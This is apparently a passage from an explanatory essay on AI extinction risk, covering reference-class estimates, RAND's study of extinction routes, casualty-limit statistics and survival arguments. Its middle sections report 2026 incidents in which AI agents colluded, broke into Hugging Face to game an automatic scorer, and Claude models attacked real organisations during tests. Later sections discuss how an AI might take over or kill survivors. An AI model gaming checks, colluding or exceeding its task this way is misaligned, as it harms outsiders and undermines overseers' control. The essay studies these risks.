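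The figure for inventions comes almost entirely from a statistical assumption, because no invention has caused human extinction. Under Freitas-Groff's starting assumption, the estimate after n threatening inventions and no human extinction is 0.5/(n + 1). Counting 7 such inventions gives about 6%, and counting 81 gives 0.6%.

Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and non-academic, and at least one of the averages is wrong. The reported arithmetic mean for the share of the economy that AI might take over is 30.5%, which is below the lowest estimate of 34.3%. We should treat the other averages with some caution too.

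A larger problem is that the species class contains essentially one case. Humans are the only species to have become so much more capable than the rest, and the different estimates mostly measure that single event in different ways. Steinhardt looked for evidence on whether more intelligent species often drive less intelligent ones extinct and didn't find any. The closest was a 2022 study which concluded that more intelligent mammals were less likely to die out, but this finding is about the species at risk of extinction, not the species causing it.

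Using the share of species driven extinct as the chance of human extinction also assumes that humanity is like a species picked at random. Most species are insects and plants, which usually survived because people had no use for them or couldn't remove them. Large animals that were worth eating or needed a lot of land survived much less often. An AI that wanted land, energy or safety from interference would have more reason to remove people than people have had to remove most insects.

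Humans also control the lives of many surviving animals. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time because people raise them for meat and eggs. Freitas-Groff's estimates similarly suggest that people are more likely to lose control of much of what they have than to die out. Across the reference classes, the average chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 is between about 0.03% and 4%, while the average share of current human resources that it would control is between 16% and 26%.

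### Break-ins by AI agents in 2026

In several incidents in 2026, AI systems did small, non-lethal harm while pursuing another goal. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. Roughly 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

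METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent a team to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that many agents had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and had looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. The team judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had first said that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

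The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. They broke into Hugging Face for information about this check, which OpenAI had not set up. An indifferent optimizer with false beliefs could do harm that doesn't even serve its own goal, and a forecaster who assumed that it always acted efficiently would miss this.

In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they joined because they expected it to help the group. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. These agents could identify the harm, whereas in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model the AI's objective omits what people care about. In practice, giving something too little weight can have the same effect as leaving it out.

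Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during security tests. The models had instructions to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The incidents involved six of the reviewed runs, or about one in 23,500.

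The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued in all four of its runs, even after its reasoning had identified the target as a real company. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet but concluded that it was still in a simulation. It released harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company it did not know about and had not targeted. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

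Anthropic saw no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic was judging its own products, but the false information in the instructions supports its view for much of the harm, since a model that believes it is attacking a simulation isn't indifferent to real victims. Opus 4.7 is the better example of indifference, though in two of its four runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

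Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) has since added a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder reports that, before the attack on Hugging Face, METR had also documented 44 cases in which agents from several companies acted against their users' intentions. These cases show that AI agents can damage outsiders while working on something else, but we can't infer from them how severe the damage could become. In its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, METR did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse under other conditions.

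### Whether people could respond in time

The animals that humans wiped out couldn't understand what was happening to them or change what humans wanted. People have much better prospects with AI because, at least for now, they can retrain it or switch it off. Humans also never had to bargain with animals like Steller's sea cow, but an AI might have reasons to bargain with people who could still hurt it.

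Humans have also saved some species by restoring habitat and removing introduced predators, although Mongabay describes this success as uneven and much smaller than the overall losses. This is weak evidence that a misaligned AI would spare us. People protect pandas and whales because enough people care about them, so the comparison is reassuring only if training leaves an AI with some real concern for us.

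Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how human oversight can make even an incomplete objective safe. People review the results at regular intervals, then change the objective or switch the AI off. In their model, this works only if the objective includes the features that matter most at the time and the AI doesn't waste resources, leaves people able to intervene, and doesn't change the world too much between reviews.

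In the land example, suppose people review the AI once a year. If it converts 1 unit a month, it has taken 12 units of farmland by the first review, and nobody has starved. If it converts 5 units a month, it has taken 60 units, and 40 million people are dead. The goal and the oversight are the same in both cases, so a more capable AI could be more dangerous simply because it gets more done before anyone checks.

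The 2026 incidents give some idea of how long it can take to notice a break-in. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after the main attack began. Anthropic did not find its January incident until August. When it contacted the organisations involved in the first three incidents, neither of the two it could reach had noticed the break-in. But Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble.

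Investigators may also have to rely on AI to find out what an AI has done. Wijk and colleagues had six days to examine more than a thousand very long records, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected any. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Greenblatt expects future models to be less trustworthy in this role. Cotra, another investigator, wrote that she wasn't sure there would be another warning before it was too late, a personal judgement that the investigation didn't test.

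## What limits remain when human limits are removed

An AI that nobody stopped in time might still kill far fewer people than it intended. The attacker, the defenders and the physical world each limit an attack's death toll. The attacker's limit is the smaller of the toll it wants and the toll it is able to cause. The defenders' limit is the largest toll an attack could reach despite their efforts. The physical limit depends on factors such as how many people there are, how far apart they live, and how long manufacturing takes.

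The casualty ceiling is the lowest of the three limits. Removing the attacker's limit therefore raises the ceiling only to the lower of the other two, as in this example with invented numbers.

| Situation | Attacker's limit | Defenders' limit | Physical limit | Casualty ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human attacker | 1,000 | 50,000 | 10 million | 1,000 |
| AI without a limit of its own | None | 50,000 | 10 million | 50,000 |
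| The AI also defeats the defenders | None | None | 10 million | 10 million |
| The AI then finds a better method | None | None | 1 billion | 1 billion |

If defenders could stop every attack above 2,000 deaths, removing the attacker's limit would only double the ceiling. Records of human attacks seldom show where the defenders' limit lies, because few attackers get that far. For example, if attackers' limits followed a power law starting at 10 deaths, with α = 1.4, and defenders could stop only attacks above 50,000 deaths, about one human attack in 150,000 would reach the defenders' limit. An AI held back only by the defenders could reach it every time.

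The limits also affect one another. Defences hold only while the defenders survive each attack and learn from it in time, and a stronger attacker makes both harder. Many physical limits apply to only one method, so an attacker who is short of warheads can use something else.

### The largest recorded tolls and the world's population

The number of people alive is the only limit on deaths we can be sure of, and it is far higher than any recorded death toll. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. The table compares the largest of them with the 2001 attack on New York.

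| Event | Deaths | Share of the world's population at the time | Increase needed to reach 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on New York, 2001 | 2,749 | 0.00004% | 2.9 million times |
| Second World War | 73 million | 3.2% | 110 times |
| Wars of the Three Kingdoms, China, third century | 38 million | 19% | 210 times |

The Second World War killed about 27,000 times as many people as the attack on New York, with older technology. So the limit on the size of terrorist attacks must have come from the attackers and the defenders, not from the physical world.

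The 19% may be too high. Cirillo and Taleb warn that historians often group separate conflicts under one name, and the name used here covers at least 60 years. They also note that the apparent population loss in another Chinese war, the eighth-century An Lushan rebellion, may partly be an undercount, because fewer officials were left to count people for tax, and the same could be true here.

The old figures also understate what is possible now. Cirillo and Taleb point out that a war in ancient Italy could not kill anyone in Australia, whereas a modern war could spread everywhere. For most of the record, a war's maximum death toll was the number of people within its reach, not the population of the world.

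### Fitting a tail that has to end

War deaths have such a heavy tail that the fitted average is infinite, which is impossible with a finite population. Cirillo and Taleb developed a three-step method designed to use the standard statistical tools for unlimited tails while accounting for the limit set by population size.

They first express each war's deaths as a share of the people then alive and multiply by 7.2 billion, the world's population in 2015. On this scale the Second World War killed about 230 million. They then transform each toll y:

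φ(y) = L − H ln((H − y) / (H − L))

Here L is the smallest toll in the analysis and H is the ceiling of 7.2 billion. For most wars, the toll y is tiny compared with H, so the transformation barely changes it. As y approaches H, the term H − y approaches zero and φ(y) grows without limit.

The transformed tolls have no upper bound, so Cirillo and Taleb can fit a generalised Pareto distribution to those above 145,000. They estimate its shape parameter ξ at 1.59, with a standard error of 0.13. The tail exponent is 1/ξ, or 0.63, the same as Chatterjee and Chakrabarti's value for wars. Finally, they convert the fitted curve back into actual deaths, which restores the ceiling and makes the average finite.

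They call this average the shadow mean and put it at 36.9 million deaths for wars above the threshold. The recorded wars average 17.7 million. A recorded average tends to be too low when the tail is this heavy, because the enormous events that would raise it are so rare that most samples contain none. (With the parameters they publish, their formula gives about 30 million, which is still 1.7 times the recorded average.)

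The tail estimate is fairly robust to gaps in the data. Cirillo and Taleb ran 100,000 trials in which they randomly removed up to a tenth of the larger conflicts, and ξ stayed above 1 in more than 99% of them. Raising the ceiling to 9 billion increases the shadow mean only to 40.4 million.

A much lower ceiling would change the average more. If no war could kill more than 1 billion people, the same fitted curve would give an average of about 16 million, slightly below the recorded average. The curve's whole increase over the recorded average therefore comes from wars with more than 1 billion deaths. The record contains hardly any wars that large, even after adjusting for population.

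The transformation also determines the curve's shape near the ceiling, where there are no data. The table shows what the published fit implies for a war above the threshold.

| Share of humanity killed | Deaths | Transformed value | Chance of at least this toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72 million | 72 million | 3.3% |
| 10% | 720 million | 759 million | 0.75% |
| 50% | 3.6 billion | 5.0 billion | 0.23% |
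| 90% | 6.5 billion | 16.6 billion | 0.11% |
| 99.99% | 7.2 billion | 66 billion | 0.045% |

On this curve, one in five wars that killed half of humanity would kill at least 99.99% of it, which no evidence supports. The formula accounts for population size but not for the growing difficulty of reaching the last survivors. The shadow mean sensibly corrects an average that is probably too low, but the curve behind it can't serve as a forecast of extinction.

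### Why killing everyone would be hard

The difficulty of reaching the last survivors is central to a 2025 RAND study. Michael Vermeer, who led it, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They tried to disprove this by examining nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering (here, deliberately heating the planet). They asked whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

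The team found no plausible way for nuclear weapons to cause extinction, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. But ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 2022 estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill over 5 billion people, mainly through famine after smoke blocked the sunlight. Another group of modellers expects much less smoke and less severe effects.

The RAND team could not rule out extinction through pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Some communities would isolate themselves, so an AI would need another way to reach them. Vermeer's article calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The report is more cautious, according to the passages in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which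 say the team couldn't determine whether extinction was likely.

Geoengineering was the strongest challenge to the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and the report concludes that enough of them could make the planet uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat that might falsify their hypothesis, although they were unsure how AI would contribute. An AI would have to organise manufacturing on a huge scale and hide it from international monitoring.

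Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the objective of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Human attackers don't face the last limit in the same form. As people died, the power supply and data centres would fail, and the AI would stop working before it could pursue the survivors. This limit protects the last few million people much better than the first few billion, and it would disappear if robots could do the maintenance.

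RAND also concluded that extinction by these three routes would be implausible unless someone was seeking it. This may be less reassuring about an indifferent optimizer than it seems, because RAND's reason in the case of geoengineering is that the work would have to be hidden from people who could stop it. An AI that had already taken control wouldn't need to hide the work, and might alter the planet for its own purposes. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a route to extinction of this kind.

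### Experiments, manufacturing and missing data

Faster thinking shortens only the thinking part of a project. Suppose a project needs four years of planning and six years of experiments and manufacturing. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster finishes the planning in a day and a half, but the project still takes six years. The AI could shorten it further only by running fewer experiments or manufacturing faster. If better planning halved the time needed for physical work, the project would take three years.

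Montague applies this kind of reasoning to biology. Developers have to design, build, test and learn in repeated rounds, which can't run at the same time because each depends on the results of the one before. Twenty rounds of three months would take five years, however quickly the designs were ready. Montague compares working without the necessary information to solving the equation Y = X + 7 without the value of X or Y, which no amount of mathematical ability makes possible. Gathering the information in secret would also be difficult, since any effects the developers could easily observe would be visible to the authorities too.

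He argues that severity also tends to limit spread, because people who become very ill stay at home or in hospital. COVID-19 killed well under 1% of those infected and spread around the world within months, while rabies kills almost everyone who develops it and has never caused a pandemic. But HIV spread for years before doctors recognised it, killed nearly everyone who went without treatment, and has caused more than 40 million deaths.

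Natural diseases don't show the worst case either. Natural selection favours strains that spread, and killing the host usually doesn't help them do that. Someone who wanted deaths would select strains for how many people they kill. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, according to the estimates ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, but that isn't an upper limit for an engineered disease. He knows of no credible way a natural pandemic alone could cause extinction, and treats engineered pathogens as a separate and more uncertain danger. Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider extinction from engineered pathogens extremely unlikely, while Toby Ord puts the chance at 1 in 30 this century.

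Evolution has one advantage over a designer, because it tests every variant in real hosts on an enormous scale. If Montague is right about the cost of testing, a designer could be looking for something far more harmful than nature produces, with a much poorer way of finding it.

Montague expects the balance to shift towards defence over time. Technology can make the early stages of an attack easier only until they take no effort, but he sees no obvious limit to how good defences can become. Even if he is right about the long run, vaccines and monitoring may not improve before someone overcomes the remaining obstacles.

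### Whether a better planner gets round the limits

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (2025) that an artificial superintelligence would defeat humanity as easily as modern chess programs defeat the best human players. A spectator can predict that the program will win without predicting its moves. On this reasoning, we could expect a superintelligence to find a way to kill everyone even if we couldn't predict the method. According to the Astral Codex Ten post *Book Review*, the book's one extinction scenario comes with the caveat that it is only an example and nobody can know for sure what would happen.

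In chess, unlike the real world, both players start with equal pieces and can see the whole board, and a program can try out millions of moves in its memory before making one. Even a perfect player loses with a lone king against a king and queen. An AI that began with few resources, in a world it couldn't fully observe or simulate, might be at a similar disadvantage. But it might also be able to wait and improve its position before anyone knew a contest had begun.

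The chess argument works better against some limits than others. A list of possible weapons drawn up in 1900 would have left out nuclear weapons, and a list drawn up now may leave out much of what a superintelligence would consider. So we can't learn much from the number of warheads in the world about methods nobody has thought of. But any method would still have to reach people wherever they live, and would take some time and material. According to Lawfare's review of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares leave open whether a misaligned AI would succeed.

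The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, raised a similar objection to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). It saw no reason for an advanced AI to restrict itself to the study's three methods. One reader answered that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the first step should be to name a strategy that would work. RAND's failure to find a nuclear route to extinction is weak evidence about an attacker who could search much better than RAND. But raising the possibility of unknown methods doesn't establish how likely they are to exist.

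An AI could also combine methods, as RAND's report acknowledges. A disease wouldn't need to be so lethal if the attacker had another way to kill those it missed. Suppose each method kills 99% of the people it can reach, and surviving one gives no protection against the next. The middle column shows how many of 8 billion people survive if every method can reach everyone. The last column shows how many survive if a million of them live where no method can reach them.

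| Methods used | Survivors if every method reaches everyone | Survivors if a million people are out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 million | 81 million |
| 2 | 800,000 | 1.8 million |
| 3 | 8,000 | 1.01 million |
| 4 | 80 | 1 million |

Combining methods threatens extinction only if they miss different people. If remoteness protects the same people from all of them, adding another makes almost no difference. After Europeans arrived in the Americas, indigenous people faced several diseases alongside conquest and forced labour. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population, but some people still survived.

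The survivors might not be safe afterwards. If an AI found and killed 10% of 800,000 survivors each year, and their numbers otherwise grew by 2% a year, fewer than 5,000 would be left after about 60 years. If it found only 1% a year, their numbers would rise. The Existential Risk Observatory argues that an AI in control of the planet would face no time limit, which matters most if its goal is to kill everyone.

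### Millions of deaths, collapse and extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory's main objection is that an AI could take control without killing most people. It points out that the Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's 9 million inhabitants. The same share of the world's population today would be about a million people. That ratio is too low to use as an estimate, because the bombing came on the fifth day of an invasion and the Germans threatened to bomb other cities. Still, conquerors seldom need to kill more than a small part of a population, and genocides have shown that killing becomes much easier once the killers are in control.

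Physical limits would do little to prevent a death toll in the millions. People killed tens of millions in the 1940s without computers or, until the last days of the war, nuclear weapons. Whether an AI could do the same depends on its abilities and those of the defenders. The Second World War required the cooperation of millions of soldiers and workers, so an AI would have to persuade people on that scale, replace them with machines, or find a method that required fewer people.

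The collapse of civilisation depends on whether the systems that keep people alive go on working, so it has no fixed death toll. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that cities would quickly become uninhabitable if power and food supplies failed. Living far apart protects people from extinction but much less from collapse, because the same supply chains serve places thousands of kilometres apart. Isolated communities would be least affected, but they are too small to keep a modern economy running.

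Collapse might not need a large attack either. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a sudden AI takeover with gradual damage to economic and political institutions, which ends when some event triggers an irreversible collapse. Suppose a society can withstand any shock smaller than 100, and this threshold falls by 5 a year. A shock of 30 would do no lasting harm now, but the same shock 14 years later would cause collapse. Statistics on deaths per event would not show this danger, because the harm builds up between events and the final shock may be no larger than earlier ones.

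Extinction is the hardest outcome to bring about, and ÓhÉigeartaigh calls it "a very high bar" even for several threats in combination. The RAND team points out that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. The long survival of the genus *Homo* is some reason for optimism about natural catastrophes, since it suggests they carry a yearly extinction risk of less than 1 in 870,000. For most of that time there were far fewer people than now, and they did not farm. But the survivors of an AI attack might lack their ancestors' skills, and they could be living on a badly damaged planet with the AI still running.

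### Four ways humanity might survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the problem from the other end. They begin with an argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and will then destroy humanity, and ask how it could fail. They find four main ways:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
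- **Alignment:** powerful AI systems have goals that prevent them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

In none of the four scenarios does an extremely powerful AI try to destroy humanity and fail because people are too dispersed. The definitions exclude this, since an "extremely powerful" AI has the abilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. If RAND's obstacles were permanent, they would count as a technical plateau. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that any plateau will last, partly because an AI might not need to be superintelligent to threaten humanity's survival. Millions of systems with roughly human abilities, in charge of much of the economy and many weapons, might be enough.

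Cappelen and colleagues also define destruction more broadly than RAND does, including a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. RAND would count Vermeer's example of 800,000 people remaining as survival, but they would count it as destruction if the population didn't recover. Evidence that extinction is physically difficult therefore does little to answer their argument.

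Humanity is destroyed only if all four protections fail, so Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances of failure, estimating each on the assumption that the earlier protections have already failed. If each has a 50% chance of failing, the risk is 0.5^4, or about 6%. An estimate of 0.01% requires 90% confidence that each protection will work. They think anyone who rules out a significant risk is unreasonably confident.

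*AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) notes that most discussions assume humanity will survive and ask what could go wrong, while the paper assumes destruction and asks what could save us. Multiplying the probabilities should give the same answer from either starting point, but people may overlook routes to survival that aren't on the list, just as RAND may have overlooked methods of attack.

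The chances are also hard to estimate because one cause could defeat several protections at once. For example, competition between companies or countries could prevent a ban and also lead developers to neglect alignment and oversight. If competition had a 10% chance of defeating all four protections, the total risk would be at least 10%, however reliable each protection looked on its own.
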